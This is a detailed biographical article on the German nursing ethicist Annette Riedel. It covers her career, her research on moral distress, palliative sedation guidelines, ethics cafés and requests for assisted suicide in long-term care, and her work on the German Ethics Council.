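# Annette Riedel: nursing ethicist at Esslingen and member of the German Ethics Council

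## Training, degrees and the professorship at Esslingen

Annette Riedel is a nursing scientist and ethicist who has taught since 2008 at Esslingen University of Applied Sciences (Hochschule Esslingen), near Stuttgart. She began as a geriatric nurse. She studies the ethical conflicts that nurses face in their daily work, above all in the care of old and dying people, and procedures that help care staff reach decisions they can justify. She has written and edited several German-language books on the subject. Since 2020 she has sat on the German Ethics Council, an independent expert body that advises the German parliament, government and public on ethical questions, chiefly in the life sciences.

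### From geriatric nursing to a doctorate

According to her German Ethics Council profile, Riedel began her career in Tübingen, where she trained as a geriatric nurse (Altenpflegerin) from 1988 to 1990. Geriatric nursing was then a separate occupation from hospital nursing, and it combined physical care with company, activities and social support for old people. Trainees learned it at a vocational school and on placements. The federal states set the rules until a uniform national law came into force in 2003.

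From 1990 to 1995 Riedel studied social pedagogy at the Protestant University of Applied Sciences in Freiburg. German universities of applied sciences focus on professional practice, and social pedagogy prepares students for social work and for education outside ordinary schools. A geriatric nurse who wanted a degree in 1990 had few options closer to nursing, because Germany had long trained nurses outside higher education and nursing degrees spread only during the 1990s.

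*Abfrage Interessenerklärung*, Riedel's declaration of interests for the Council, lists the three jobs in elderly care that followed. Five years after finishing her own training, she became head or lead teacher (the German wording covers both) of a vocational school for geriatric nursing, a post she held from 1995 to 1999. The school belonged to the Evangelische Heimstiftung, a Protestant operator of care homes. In 1999 and 2000 she worked for the city of Konstanz as a specialist adviser on elderly care, a role that typically involves planning and coordinating services for older residents. From 2000 to 2008 she was officer for residential elderly care at the Diakonisches Werk Württemberg, the regional welfare association of the Protestant Church. An officer (Referentin) in such an association usually advises its member homes on matters like quality, staffing and law. Neither the Council's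 profile nor the declaration lists any job as a bedside nurse.

Riedel did much of her further study while working in these jobs. Between 1998 and 2000 she took a university course in gerontology, the study of ageing, in Vechta, Lower Saxony, which overlapped with both her time at the school and the Konstanz post. She did postgraduate study in social welfare at the University of Heidelberg from 2003 to 2005, while she worked at the Diakonie. At that time a degree from a university of applied sciences often did not qualify graduates for a doctorate by itself, and they had to complete university coursework first. Her study at Heidelberg probably met this requirement, since she received her doctorate from the same university.

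Riedel's doctoral thesis, *Professionelle Pflege alter Menschen* ("professional care of old people", 2007, 661 pages), is about the occupation she had trained in. Its subtitle presents modern training in geriatric nursing as a response to social need and to the reforms of the nursing occupations. The library catalogue RelBib, which links the thesis to Riedel, also lists two other works under her name. One is about how geriatric-nurse training grew from a short course into a nationally uniform occupation, and the other is about using nursing records for quality assurance in the care of residents with dementia. The German National Library dates the thesis to 2007, but the Council dates the doctorate to 2008. German universities commonly let a candidate use the title only once the thesis is in print, which would explain the gap.

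Her topic was contested. Reformers wanted to merge the separate trainings for geriatric, general and children's nursing into one "generalist" course. In a dissertation at Halle on German geriatric-nurse training, Kriesten (2016) warned that old people might lose the social and age-specific care that geriatric nurses specialised in if nursing turned further towards medical procedures. Kriesten could not yet observe graduates of the new course, so the forecast relied on historical documents, expert interviews and economic analysis.

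Riedel's work came to follow the reform of nursing training. She and her Esslingen colleague Anne-Christin Linde arranged their edited practice book, *Ethische Reflexion in der Pflege* (2018), with joint training in mind, as they explain in the preface. The chapters start from experiences such as suffering, hope, grief and vulnerability, because these tie nursing less closely to age groups, settings or diagnoses. The generalist course has been in force since January 2020, as Riedel, Schlögl-Flierl and colleagues (2025) noted in *Das Wohl der pflegebedürftigen Menschen und der Pflegenden*, a presentation to the Council.

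### A chair first, the habilitation eleven years later

Riedel became a professor at Esslingen in 2008. Only in 2019 did she complete her habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that certifies a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university. For generations, traditional universities normally required the habilitation for a chair. Universities of applied sciences, such as Esslingen, instead look for a degree, normally a doctorate, and several years of professional practice, most of it outside higher education. By 2008 Riedel had thirteen years of practice in training, local government and a welfare association, which was close to the standard preparation for her post.

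It also mattered that nursing science was a young subject. Hochschule Esslingen's *25 Jahre Pflegestudiengänge* (2024) marked 25 years of nursing degrees there, which puts their start in 1999. Astrid Elsbernd, one of Riedel's fellow professors of nursing science, has held her chair since that year. A discipline at that stage has few candidates trained in it and has to take its first professors from neighbouring fields. Riedel fits this pattern, since none of the pre-2019 degree courses in her profile had nursing science in its name. In her statement for the anniversary, she told nurses that they share a responsibility to join current debates and so help shape the future of their profession.

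Riedel earned two more qualifications while she held the chair. From 2011 to 2013 she took a Master of Palliative Care at the University of Freiburg, studying care that aims to relieve suffering and improve quality of life for people with incurable illness. A master's degree after a doctorate is unusual, and hers seems to have been a deliberate move into a clinical field in which she wanted to do research. Her habilitation thesis at the University of Osnabrück, *Palliative Sedierung im stationären Hospiz* (2020), is in that field and examines palliative sedation in hospices. The habilitation added "habil." to her "Dr. phil." and gave her the *venia legendi*, the formal permission to teach at university level, for health sciences with a focus on nursing sciences. The thesis's author note lists her first as a geriatric nurse, then as a gerontologist, and only after that as the holder of a master's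 degree and a chair.

Nurses today can take a more direct route. Hochschule Esslingen's *People* lists Fabian Graeb, a researcher who qualified as a nurse in 2006, completed a bachelor's degree in nursing education and a master's in nursing science at Esslingen in 2016 and 2017, and finished a doctorate in 2023. *Neuer Pflegestudiengang startet* (Rathmann, 2024) announced another Esslingen degree, "Nursing and Health", for people who already hold a vocational nursing qualification, including geriatric nurses. The programme covers nursing and health sciences, pedagogy, and leadership.

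Students can now also pursue a doctorate at Esslingen. German universities of applied sciences long had no right to award doctorates, but those in Baden-Württemberg have formed a joint doctoral association, to which Riedel belongs. According to the science news service idw, more than ten doctoral candidates have enrolled at Esslingen through it. One of them, Karen Klotz, earned her master's in nursing science there and works on a project that Riedel leads with the psychologist Thomas Heidenreich.

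Riedel is pessimistic about how far any of this reaches the homes where geriatric nurses work. Augsburger (2026), in *Protokoll Nationales Austauschtreffen online*, minuted a talk that she gave to a Swiss network in April 2026. Riedel reported that hardly any nurses with degrees work yet in German long-term care, meaning lasting help with daily life at home or in an institution. No rules require homes to employ them, and the official method for calculating staff numbers shifts tasks to less qualified workers. She called this a "silent deprofessionalisation". The minutes are Augsburger's summary, but they put that phrase in quotation marks as Riedel's.

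### What the post covers

The title of Riedel's chair varies between sources. She is "Professor for Nursing Sciences and Ethics in Nursing and Nursing Education" in the Council's English profile and "Professor of Nursing Science" on the university's staff page. In her declaration of interests, she uses a title that translates as professor of nursing science and ethics. All three sources give 2008 as the starting date, so the titles differ only in detail and there is no sign that she changed posts.

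The chair belongs to the faculty of social work, education and nursing. Hochschule Esslingen describes the chair's research focus as ethical issues in nursing practice, in particular how nurses deal with ethical conflicts and what these conflicts may mean for their professional role. Further interests are palliative care, assisted suicide and suicide prevention. She mainly teaches nursing science and ethics. Teaching is a large part of such a job, since professors at universities of applied sciences usually teach about twice as many hours as those at traditional universities.

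Riedel is not the only professor in the faculty who works on ethics. Christiane Gödecke, professor of nursing science since 2018, also works on nursing ethics and care ethics, while Mechthild Löwenstein holds a separate chair in nursing education. The longer title in the Council's profile is therefore best read as describing the areas where Riedel's ethics applies, nursing practice and the education of nurses. Outside the university, she regularly advises health-care institutions and associations on nursing ethics.

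### Nursing ethics and care ethics

Nursing ethics is the study of what nurses owe the people they care for and of the conflicts that arise in giving care. Hartmut Remmers, a nursing scientist at Osnabrück, opens the collection by Riedel and Linde with the case of a 65-year-old woman who has a neuromuscular disease and lives at home with her husband. She depends on a ventilator, and nurses are with her around the clock. She can hardly speak and has turned down a computer that would let her talk by moving her eyes. Instead, she and the nurses have memorised a numbered alphabet. A nurse recites the letters and watches her eyelids for the signal to stop. She is fed through a tube but likes to eat a little by mouth at midday. This takes up to two hours, and food could enter her lungs, a risk she knows about and accepts.

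The nurse in this account makes moral choices all day, even though nothing dramatic happens. Riedel's main principles help to sort these choices. In her statement for the Council, she names "respect for autonomy, preservation of dignity, social participation and justice" as central to nursing ethics. She wrote the statement for Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor* (2020), the leaflet in which new members introduce themselves, and kept this wording in the 2024 version, at the start of her second term.

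This list is easy to apply to Remmers's case, though he does not do so himself. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about her own life, and it covers both the risky lunch and the refusal of the computer. Dignity is at stake in the hour-long morning wash, when the nurse explains each step to a woman who cannot move away. Participation means a continuing share in social life, which here includes a visit from a former fellow patient and going through the alphabet slowly enough for her to answer. Justice concerns the distribution of care, and here one person has a nurse day and night in a country short of nurses.

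Most textbooks of medical ethics use a slightly different set of four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respect for autonomy, and justice. Georg Marckmann, then president of the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, sets these out in his foreword to the same book and holds that they bind everyone in health care alike. Riedel's list shares autonomy and justice with his, but has dignity and participation instead of doing good and avoiding harm. A few lines of self-introduction are too little to build a theory on, but her choice suits long-term care, where cure is often impossible and people may live in an institution for years. *Ethik im Gesundheitswesen* (Riedel and Lehmeyer 2022), a reference work of more than sixty chapters that she edited with Sonja Lehmeyer, similarly gives human dignity, human rights and participation a chapter each in its part on ethical foundations.

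Care ethics is different from nursing ethics, a point that Rouven Porz, a medical ethicist in Bern, made the title of his chapter for Riedel and Linde. Nursing ethics is named after an occupation, while care ethics is an approach in moral philosophy with roots in the work of the American psychologist Carol Gilligan in the early 1980s. Care ethicists start from people's dependence on one another and judge conduct by how attentively someone responds to a particular person's need. The approach applies to parents and neighbours as much as to nurses, and a nurse can reason about a conflict without it. Riedel draws on both, and her statement for the Council adds "mindful care relationships" to the four principles.

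Her contributors disagree about whether nurses need an ethics of their own. Marckmann thinks nursing ethics is simply general health-care ethics applied to nursing situations, and he attributes any greater emphasis on relationships to the fact that nurses spend more time with patients than doctors do. Remmers wants criteria that set it apart from standard medical ethics. He argues that a nurse has to stay open to gestures, expressions and moods, and is personally involved in a way that no set of findings can replace, whereas doctors increasingly encounter the patient as data. The two positions are compatible if nurses are in a position to notice different things but the same norms apply to them. Riedel and Lehmeyer come close to this view in their preface, where they write that the health professions appeal to different ethical traditions and argue along different lines, so people who look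 after the same patient need to practise seeing the case from each other's side.

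## Research and teaching on ethical decisions in nursing

### Moral choices on an understaffed shift

Nurses need time to see a case from several sides, and in German care homes they often have little. In *Pflegeethik und der Auftrag der Pflege* (2023), Riedel and her co-author Sabine Wöhlke, who works on health sciences and ethics in Hamburg, noted that some nurses report being responsible for more than fifty residents with only two assistants. A nurse on such a shift has to choose whose call to leave unanswered, whom to help with eating and drinking, and who stays in bed because nobody is free to move them into a wheelchair. Nurses make these choices every day, but they have no authority over the staffing that makes them necessary. Riedel and Wöhlke treat them as moral choices because each one leaves somebody without care they need.

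Under the International Council of Nurses' code of ethics, nurses are personally accountable for ethical practice and should oppose unethical practices and working environments. Wöhlke and Riedel use this code as their standard and do not see nurses only as victims of bad conditions. But they conclude that the daily routine of care homes often leaves no room for ethical reflection.

Wöhlke and Riedel base much of their case on the staffing of care homes. Across German nursing, qualified nurses made up 63 per cent of the 1.7 million employees and assistants 29 per cent. In care homes the shares were 49 and 47 per cent. Assistants train on 27 different courses of one or two years, which makes it hard to know what a colleague has learned, and qualified nurses spend much of their time delegating and checking. From this they infer that homes short of well-trained staff can no longer guarantee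 an ethical attitude in care. The figures do not establish this, since an assistant with a year's training may overlook a resident's need for care and still treat a frightened person with great respect. Wöhlke and Riedel present no observations of how assistants behave. In their discussion article, they call for long-term studies inside care homes, with residents and staff as active partners in the research.

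### Moral distress

Wöhlke and Riedel use the term "moral stress" for what other researchers usually call moral distress, the strain on nurses who have to carry out or omit care against their moral convictions. They link it to guilt, shame, anger and self-doubt. Some nurses protect themselves by avoiding certain situations or no longer thinking about what they do, and some leave the occupation.

Riedel's team has also used a broader definition. *Assisted Suicide and Suicide Prevention* (Klotz, Haug and colleagues, 2025), a study Riedel co-wrote, includes the strain caused by moral dilemmas and by uncertainty about what is right. The choice of definition affects the remedy. A nurse who knows that a resident should get up but has nobody to help lift her needs another colleague more than training. A clear procedure or practice in moral reasoning may help a good deal when a nurse does not know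 whether to keep coaxing a dying man to eat. The tools Riedel has developed mostly help with this kind of uncertainty.

Riedel edited *Moralische Belastung von Pflegefachpersonen* (2023), a book on moral distress among nurses, with Sonja Lehmeyer and Magdalene Goldbach. Its subtitle refers to background, interventions and strategies. The three editors contributed a model of how moral distress arises and how it affects nurses. Other chapters cover moral resilience, ethics education throughout a career, and ways to relieve nurses of moral strain. The editors call their model descriptive. It explains how the elements of moral distress are related but does not establish which interventions reduce it.

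They had published an earlier model in *Ethik im Gesundheitswesen*, the 2022 handbook edited by Riedel and Lehmeyer. The handbook also has chapters on nurses' distress during the COVID-19 pandemic, on the ethics café and on how future nurses acquire ethical competence. In their preface, the editors explain that they want to prompt readers to question their own practice more than to give ready answers to urgent ethical questions.

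Klotz and colleagues recommend strengthening nurses' resilience together with measures in teams, institutions, the profession and society, so that the responsibility does not fall on individuals alone. They partly agree with the objection that a focus on resilience asks individual nurses to put up with conditions their employers ought to change.

### An ethics guideline for palliative sedation

Riedel's first large project in this area was an ethics guideline, a written procedure that helps care staff make a recurring type of ethical decision. It covers palliative sedation, in which doctors use drugs to lower a dying patient's consciousness because nothing else relieves the suffering. Her habilitation thesis, *Palliative Sedierung im stationären Hospiz*, deals with the most far-reaching form, continuous deep sedation at the end of life.

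This decision is hard to revisit because a deeply sedated patient can no longer say what he or she wants. The team therefore has to settle beforehand whether the suffering cannot be relieved any other way and whether the patient has understood and agreed. This is harder in German hospices because nurses run them from day to day, while the doctors usually come in from outside. Nurses are therefore often the first to hear a patient ask for sedation, although only a doctor can order it.

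Riedel used participatory research, in which the people whose work is being studied help shape the results. She worked with hospice practitioners to collect the ethical questions and uncertainties that kept coming up around sedation. In response, she developed the guideline, which gives teams a concrete procedure for reaching a decision they can justify. Clinical guidelines cover other matters, such as when sedation is medically appropriate and how to monitor the patient.

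Riedel had earlier published recommendations on writing ethics guidelines for health-care institutions, with Gerald Neitzke and three others in 2015, according to a bibliography from the bookseller Mabuse-Buchversand. The Akademie für Ethik in der Medizin (2024), the German professional society for medical ethics, draws on her later work in its own recommendations. It regards a structured and participatory process as a defining feature of such guidelines. It recommends that the people who develop one, such as a hospital's ethics committee, set out their procedure openly and decide how staff will introduce the guideline. The academy expects this to lead to better decisions and to give staff, patients and relatives legal and ethical relief.

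These are expected benefits, and evidence for them is thin. Riedel's thesis shows that a researcher can develop a guideline with hospice staff, but showing that teams decide better with it would require comparing hospices that use it with hospices that do not. The selection of her publications in the German Ethics Council's profile *Annette Riedel* includes a 2023 chapter on the continuing debate about deep sedation, but no such comparison. Staff participation gives some reason for confidence, because staff are more likely to use a procedure that addresses questions they raised.

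Critics of guidelines doubt that a general text can do justice to a particular person. A nurse in one of the focus groups held by Klotz and colleagues said "There is no one-size-fits-all approach", while others in the study asked for clear guidelines. A procedure that prescribes questions and leaves the answers open can accommodate both wishes. Staff may also fill in the form and stop thinking. Wöhlke and Riedel address this risk in their discussion of the international code of ethics, which they say gives nurses a direction but still requires them to conduct the ethical discussion themselves. The same is true of a guideline, and nurses need time for that discussion.

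### The ethics café

Nursing trainees meet ethical conflicts from their first placement, before they have learned to deal with them. Riedel and Lehmeyer recommend the ethics café for these trainees in *Das Ethik-Café als Methode der Ethikkompetenzentwicklung von Auszubildenden in der Pflege* (2024). The format goes back to the French *cafés philosophiques*, and ethics consultants in health care have used it for some time. Trainees sit in small groups around tables with coffee or tea and food, and a teacher moderates. The room should feel different from a classroom, because people admit doubts more easily in a relaxed setting.

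A session starts from a film, a written case or something a trainee has experienced. For example, a trainee might report that an old woman stayed in bed all morning because the nurse in charge had decided to get other residents up first. Riedel and Lehmeyer structure the discussion in three steps from a textbook by Arie van der Arend and Chris Gastmans.

1. **The facts.** The group describes the situation and the trainee's unease about it. Did the woman want to get up? Was there a medical reason to let her rest? Trainees learn here to separate a real ethical question from a gap in their professional knowledge, which a textbook could close.
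2. **The values.** The group names the values at stake and weighs them. In this case they might be the woman's dignity and her share in social life, against fairness to the other residents. Trainees take up the positions of different people, including the nurse they were inclined to blame.
3. **The conclusion.** The group puts into words a conclusion that it can justify, and the teacher records the results on a flipchart or pinboard.

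In the café, the group tries to understand why the situation is difficult and practises giving reasons. It does not have to solve the conflict, whereas a team in an ethics case consultation needs a decision about a particular patient. The teacher keeps the discussion from becoming purely technical, asks for views nobody has put forward, and makes sure no one disparages another person's values. Attendance is compulsory, unlike at public ethics cafés, but trainees decide how much they say.

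As evidence, Riedel and Lehmeyer cite a qualitative study by Katri Manninen and colleagues (2020), who concluded that their "Ethical Coffee Room" "seems to be a promising learning activity". This support is modest, because Manninen's students came from several countries and met online rather than around a shared table, and a qualitative study cannot show how much better they became at handling conflicts. Riedel and Lehmeyer themselves write that even a skilled teacher cannot guarantee success with the method, and that the test of ethics education is whether it affects professional practice.

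They also warn that a trainee who learns to notice more moral problems may suffer more from those she cannot change. Riedel and Lehmeyer respond that the café also relieves trainees, because they can talk about a distressing experience soon afterwards and learn that their unease was a sign of competence. This answer seems sensible, but testing it would require following trainees into their first jobs.

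Others object to teaching ethics at all. The theologian Ulrich Körtner, in *Pflegeethik*, opened a lecture by voicing the complaint that nurses already struggle with ever more standards, evaluations and paperwork, and now have to be competent in ethics too. Esslingen's reply is that every nursing situation already has a moral side, so trainees will face these conflicts whether or not a school prepares them. An ethics café also takes little time. This addresses the charge that ethics is optional, but not the complaint about workload. Riedel and Lehmeyer concede that the ethical standard they teach tends to be unachievable in everyday nursing.

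### Building ethical competence in stages

One café will not make anyone competent, so Riedel and Lehmeyer place it in a spiral curriculum spanning the three years of training. Trainees return repeatedly to situations with a moral side, and each time the ethical conflict is more complex, more people have a stake in it, or the circumstances are more difficult. A beginner might discuss whether to knock before entering a resident's room, while a trainee close to the final examination might discuss a resident with dementia who refuses food, a daughter who wants tube feeding and a doctor who is undecided.

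They define ethical competence as a nurse's ability to notice a moral conflict, name it in front of colleagues from other professions, examine her own position, argue for a view and then carry out what the team has agreed. This takes courage and a belief that she can handle such conflicts. The definition builds on recommendations that Riedel and eight colleagues wrote in 2017 for a section of the Academy for Ethics in Medicine. Legal rules in force since 2020 require trainees to demonstrate ethical competence in their intermediate and final examinations.

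No single method covers all these parts. Teachers can also use simulations, reflective writing, role play or moderated case discussions. In a 2019 article in the journal *Ethik in der Medizin*, Riedel examined what university nursing students could learn by developing an ethics guideline themselves, which would turn her research method into a teaching method. One suggestion in the national framework curricula is that trainees sit in on a hospital ethics committee. Riedel and Lehmeyer think that watching others deliberate is not enough, and that teachers have to prepare such visits and work through them afterwards.

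Riedel, Lehmeyer and Monteverde (2022) argue that schools and workplaces should coordinate their ethics teaching and both make room for reflection. Trainees often find that colleagues on a placement handle conflicts differently from how the trainees were taught at school. The case for a staged, spiral curriculum rests on similar educational reasoning. People plausibly learn difficult judgements gradually, but Riedel and Lehmeyer do not compare trainees who went through such a curriculum with trainees who did not.

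### Attention: when old people ask for assisted suicide

In Riedel's largest current project, Attention, she and Heidenreich lead a team studying how nurses in long-term care should respond when an old person asks for assisted suicide. The project combines guidelines, participation and training. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised assisted suicide as a legal option in 2020, provided that the person decides freely, after careful thought and with lasting conviction. Nurses also share responsibility for suicide prevention. They have to take the request seriously while finding out what prompted it, which can be anything from a calm acceptance of death to an acute crisis.

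Older people who depend on care are especially vulnerable in decisions about assisted dying. Seidlein, Riedel and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing ethical dimensions of euthanasia and medically assisted suicide for older people*, point out that chronic illness and frailty can lead to isolation, loneliness and hopelessness. Some of these causes can be changed, so a nurse who simply accepts a request to die may miss a chance to help.

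The Federal Ministry of Health is funding the project from September 2024 to August 2027. According to Hochschule Esslingen's *Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz älterer Menschen in der stationären und ambulanten Langzeitpflege*, the team is working in five phases to develop practice guidelines for professional conduct and ethics guidelines for the moral questions.

Phase I consisted of two literature reviews. In *Nurses' roles and responsibilities in suicide prevention*, Riedel, Feinauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated 25 sources from different countries and found six roles for nurses: recognising risk early, building relationships, educating and speaking up for people, managing risk, working with other professions and looking after themselves. They also saw a need for clear protocols. The other review, on nurses' moral distress in connection with assisted dying, also appeared in 2025, according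 to Hochschule Esslingen's *Project News*.

For phase II, Klotz and colleagues held twelve focus groups between February and September 2025 with 96 nurses from six organisations in the south and mid-west of Germany. Of these nurses, 73 worked in care homes and 23 in home care. Sessions lasted two and a half hours on average. Participants first wrote their thoughts on cards or in a chat and then discussed them. The researchers did not record the sessions, so that people would speak freely.

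Views ranged from outright refusal to support. The groups most often named care versus self-determination as the conflict of values that mattered most to them. Some nurses were more willing to accept a request from a very old person. Klotz and colleagues see this as a possible sign of ageism, because such an attitude could weaken prevention for the people who need it. One nurse believed that assisted suicide was illegal in Germany. Others worried about having to take part against their will, although both the court and the international code of ethics protect their right to refuse. Many lacked time for the conversations they thought necessary, and one described overbooked specialists who offered only medication where psychotherapy would have helped more.

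The team infers from what participants wrote and said that nurses in this position probably experience moral distress. The published results include no measurement of it. Some participants had never received a request for assisted suicide, so some answers were hypothetical. Managers sat in some of the groups, which may have made their staff more cautious. The researchers had no recordings and relied on written notes.

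Phase III is a Delphi survey, a method in which a group moves towards agreement over several rounds of anonymous questions. Hochschule Esslingen's *Informations- und Aufklärungsschreiben für die Online-Befragung zur Bewertung der Leitlinien* sets out two rounds of about thirty minutes each, for February to March and May to June 2026. In the first round, nurses comment on the draft guidelines. In the second, the researchers return to points on which opinions differed widely, and afterwards they revise the drafts. The letter also offers participants a conversation with Heidenreich, a psychotherapist, if the questions bring back distressing experiences.

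Hochschule Esslingen's *Requests for Assisted Suicide from Elderly People* gave June 2026 as the date for the revised guidelines, the same month the second round was due to end. In phase IV, nurses, residents' advisory boards and representatives of families assess whether they find the guidelines suitable. Phase V includes training for nurses in the participating organisations and an online survey to evaluate the training.

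This design can show whether nurses find the guidelines reasonable and whether the training helps them. It is harder to establish whether old people in despair receive better help, and the published plan includes no comparison with homes that work without the guidelines. Klotz and colleagues call for studies that measure how training affects nurses' moral resilience and their moral self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they can handle ethically difficult situations. Karen Klotz has taken up part of this question in her doctoral research. She is studying moral distress and moral self-efficacy among long-term care nurses who encounter wishes to die, according to Hochschule Esslingen's *Promovieren an einer HAW* (2025).

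## The German Ethics Council and other ethics bodies

Riedel's guidelines and ethics cafés are meant for the staff of a particular hospice, home or school. On the German Ethics Council she deals with many of the same conflicts at national level, where her readers include the politicians who decide on staffing rules and insurance benefits. Neither parliament nor government has to follow the Council's advice.

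### Mandate and members

The Council's legal basis is the Ethics Council Act of 2007. According to a research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the Council first met on 11 April 2008 and replaced the National Ethics Council, which the federal government had set up in 2001. The German Ethics Council is independent and bound only by the mandate in the Act.

That mandate covers the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, "in particular" in the life sciences. Genetic testing is an obvious example, but the phrase "in particular" also allows for less obvious ones, such as understaffed care homes. The Council also has to inform the public and encourage debate.

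The Act provides for 26 members. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's leaflet, the Bundestag and the federal government each propose half of them, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them all. Members are unpaid and can serve at most two four-year terms. Members of federal or state parliaments or governments may not join. The parliamentary groups nominate candidates for the Bundestag's half, and the whole Bundestag votes on them. It rejected the far-right AfD's candidates in 2020 and 2024, so the Council started those terms with 24 and 25 members, respectively.

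### Riedel's two terms

The Social Democrats (SPD) nominated Riedel both times. The German Ethics Council's *President of German parliament Wolfgang Schäuble appoints members* (2020) lists her as one of the SPD group's three candidates, with the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the gerontologist Andreas Kruse. Riedel, like Kruse, specialised in old age. The Bundestag confirmed all three candidates on 23 April 2020, and Schäuble appointed them as of 30 April. Riedel therefore had no part in the Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), which is dated 10 March.

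In June 2024 the SPD nominated her again, together with the sociologist Jutta Allmendinger and the psychologist Cornelia Betsch (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wahl der vom Deutschen Bundestag zu benennenden Mitglieder des Deutschen Ethikrats*, 2024). The government took much longer to name its half. For months the Council consisted of four people whose terms had not yet expired, and it issued a press release urging the government to end the delay so that work could resume (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). Riedel was not one of the four because her first term had expired in the spring, which left a gap of about five months in her time on the Council.

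Bärbel Bas, then president of the Bundestag, appointed the new Council effective 10 October 2024, according to Deutscher Ethikrat (2024). Riedel's present term should therefore end in October 2028, and she cannot serve another because members can be reappointed only once.

In her statement of aims, Riedel promised to bring in the perspective of people who need help and care. She also stressed quality of life and personal integrity in "existential" situations. In her research, such situations are often those of people who are dying or who say they want to die.

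### How the Council produces an opinion

An opinion (Stellungnahme) is a report with recommendations that the Council adopts and publishes as a body. The Council can choose the topic itself, or the Bundestag or government can commission an opinion. A working group of members drafts the text and consults outside experts. The full Council discusses and revises the drafts, usually in private, and then votes. Because the text is revised collectively, it is risky to credit any passage to one member, even to the person who led the drafting. Members who disagree with the result can have their dissent printed in the opinion.

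The opinion on long-term care took almost two years. At a Council session on 23 January 2025, Riedel and colleagues presented slides on why the Council should take up the subject, why now, and what the opinion should aim to do. Their references included two federal laws then in preparation, one on training for care assistants and the other on the powers of nurses.

A public hearing followed on the afternoon of 22 January 2026. The experts announced by the German Ethics Council (2026) included the presidents of two nursing organisations, the economist Georg Cremer and a regional manager from an elderly-care provider. Manfred Schmidt, who chairs the advisory board of a home for senior citizens, also took part. The transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Ethische Herausforderungen in der häuslichen und stationären Langzeitpflege* (2026), includes a talk on ethical challenges for professional and family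 carers. The speaker said the talk was meant to show why these challenges deserve careful discussion, without dwelling on anyone's failings.

Riedel was the Council's spokesperson for this opinion, and the theologian Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl was her deputy. Mark Schweda, a philosopher and medical ethicist, helped lead the work but left the Council before publication. Some press reports overstated Riedel's role. Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher Ethikrat sieht Pflege als "Prüfstein unserer Gesellschaftspolitik"* (2026), for example, calls her the spokesperson of the whole Council. The Council's chair is the lawyer Helmut Frister, who took over in November 2024, according to Deutscher Ethikrat's *Helmut Frister neuer Vorsitzender des Deutschen Ethikrates* (2024).

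### The 2022 opinion on suicide

The German Ethics Council published *Suizid* on 22 September 2022, while parliament was debating how to regulate assisted suicide after the Constitutional Court's ruling. Its subtitle refers to responsibility, prevention and *Freiverantwortlichkeit*, which means that a person makes a decision freely and can answer for it. In the Council's view, others should respect a decision to die if the person understands the relevant facts, can weigh them, has thought the matter through and is not under undue pressure. The Council also took a broad view of prevention, arguing that society should try to keep people out of situations in which death seems to them the lesser evil.

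These two demands are hard to satisfy together in a care home. A resident may ask to die because he does not want to be a burden on his daughter. Even if he is well informed, clear-headed and consistent, better support for her might remove his reason for asking, so the people around him may respect his decision and still not have done enough.

Riedel belonged to the Council when it published the opinion, but other members led the work. Frister was spokesperson of the working group on suicide, and the theologian Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl was his deputy, according to the Council's programme for a later discussion of free responsibility (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024). The programme lists no talk by Riedel. Her documented contributions to the subject come from her research, mainly the Attention project, so the opinion is evidence of the Council's position rather than hers.

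### Long-term care: a minimum that scarcity may not breach

The Council published *Langzeitpflege als gesellschaftliche Verantwortung* ("long-term care as a responsibility of society") on 2 December 2026. The document has more than 100 pages and contains 31 recommendations. The Council said in its announcement that the document starts from care ethics and the capability approach (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026).

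The capability approach comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They argue that we should judge how well people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. Income alone is a poor guide, and so is satisfaction, since people get used to having little. Suppose two women receive the same care benefit, but one lives on the ground floor near her friends and the other lives on the fourth floor without a lift. Only the first can go out for coffee. Nussbaum adds that a just society owes everyone a threshold level of certain central capabilities.

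Care ethics, with its focus on dependence and relationships, holds that the person who gives care matters as well as the one who receives it, which a list of capabilities can miss. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since the capability approach helps to say what care should make possible, and care ethics draws attention to the people who provide it and the burden on them.

The Council sets a minimum of dignity, self-determination, well-being and participation that must hold even when resources are scarce. This minimum applies to carers as well as to people in need of care, but Unternehmen-Heute's *"Mindestmaß an Würde"* (2026), an AFP news agency report, mentions only people in need of care when it describes the minimum.

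The list is close to the four principles that Riedel has named since 2020, except that it includes well-being instead of justice. The Council uses justice, together with economic efficiency, as a standard for care as a whole. Well-being is a useful addition for people with advanced dementia, who may no longer be able to make many decisions but can still feel comfortable or frightened. The overlap does not prove that Riedel wrote the list, since these values are common in the field.

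A minimum for both sides is hard to guarantee. A nurse alone on a night shift with fifty residents may be able to protect their minimum only by sacrificing her breaks and health. The Council also accepts that carers already ration care, deciding who goes without some of the care they need. This is consistent with a minimum only if every resident still gets that minimum. Postponing a walk might be acceptable, but leaving someone hungry or in wet clothes would not be. If there are too few staff even for the basics, the principle doesn't settle what the nurse should do, but it does imply that the people who fund and organise care have failed.

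### Families, nurses and neighbours

About 86 per cent of people in need of care in Germany live at home. Relatives look after most of them, with help from friends and neighbours, and most of these carers are women. The German Ethics Council cites health economists who value this unpaid work at about 206 billion euros a year. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed hourly wage, but even a much lower figure would show how far the system relies on families.

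The Council therefore recommends respite services throughout the country, easily accessible advice, and a well-organised mix of family and professional help based on people's needs. It also wants politicians to consider ways to compensate carers more precisely for their financial losses. For example, a daughter who halves her working hours at 55 loses part of her wages now and part of her pension later, and respite services do not replace that income.

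For professional care, the Council wants nurses to have clearer and wider powers and the law to recognise new nursing roles that require a master's degree. It also recommends an ethics culture in care homes and home-care services, so that staff can discuss moral conflicts openly and nurses do not have to bear rationing decisions alone. This recommendation is close to what Riedel has taught for years. It has the same limitation as her ethics cafés, since some people still have to wait for help even when a team shares the decision.

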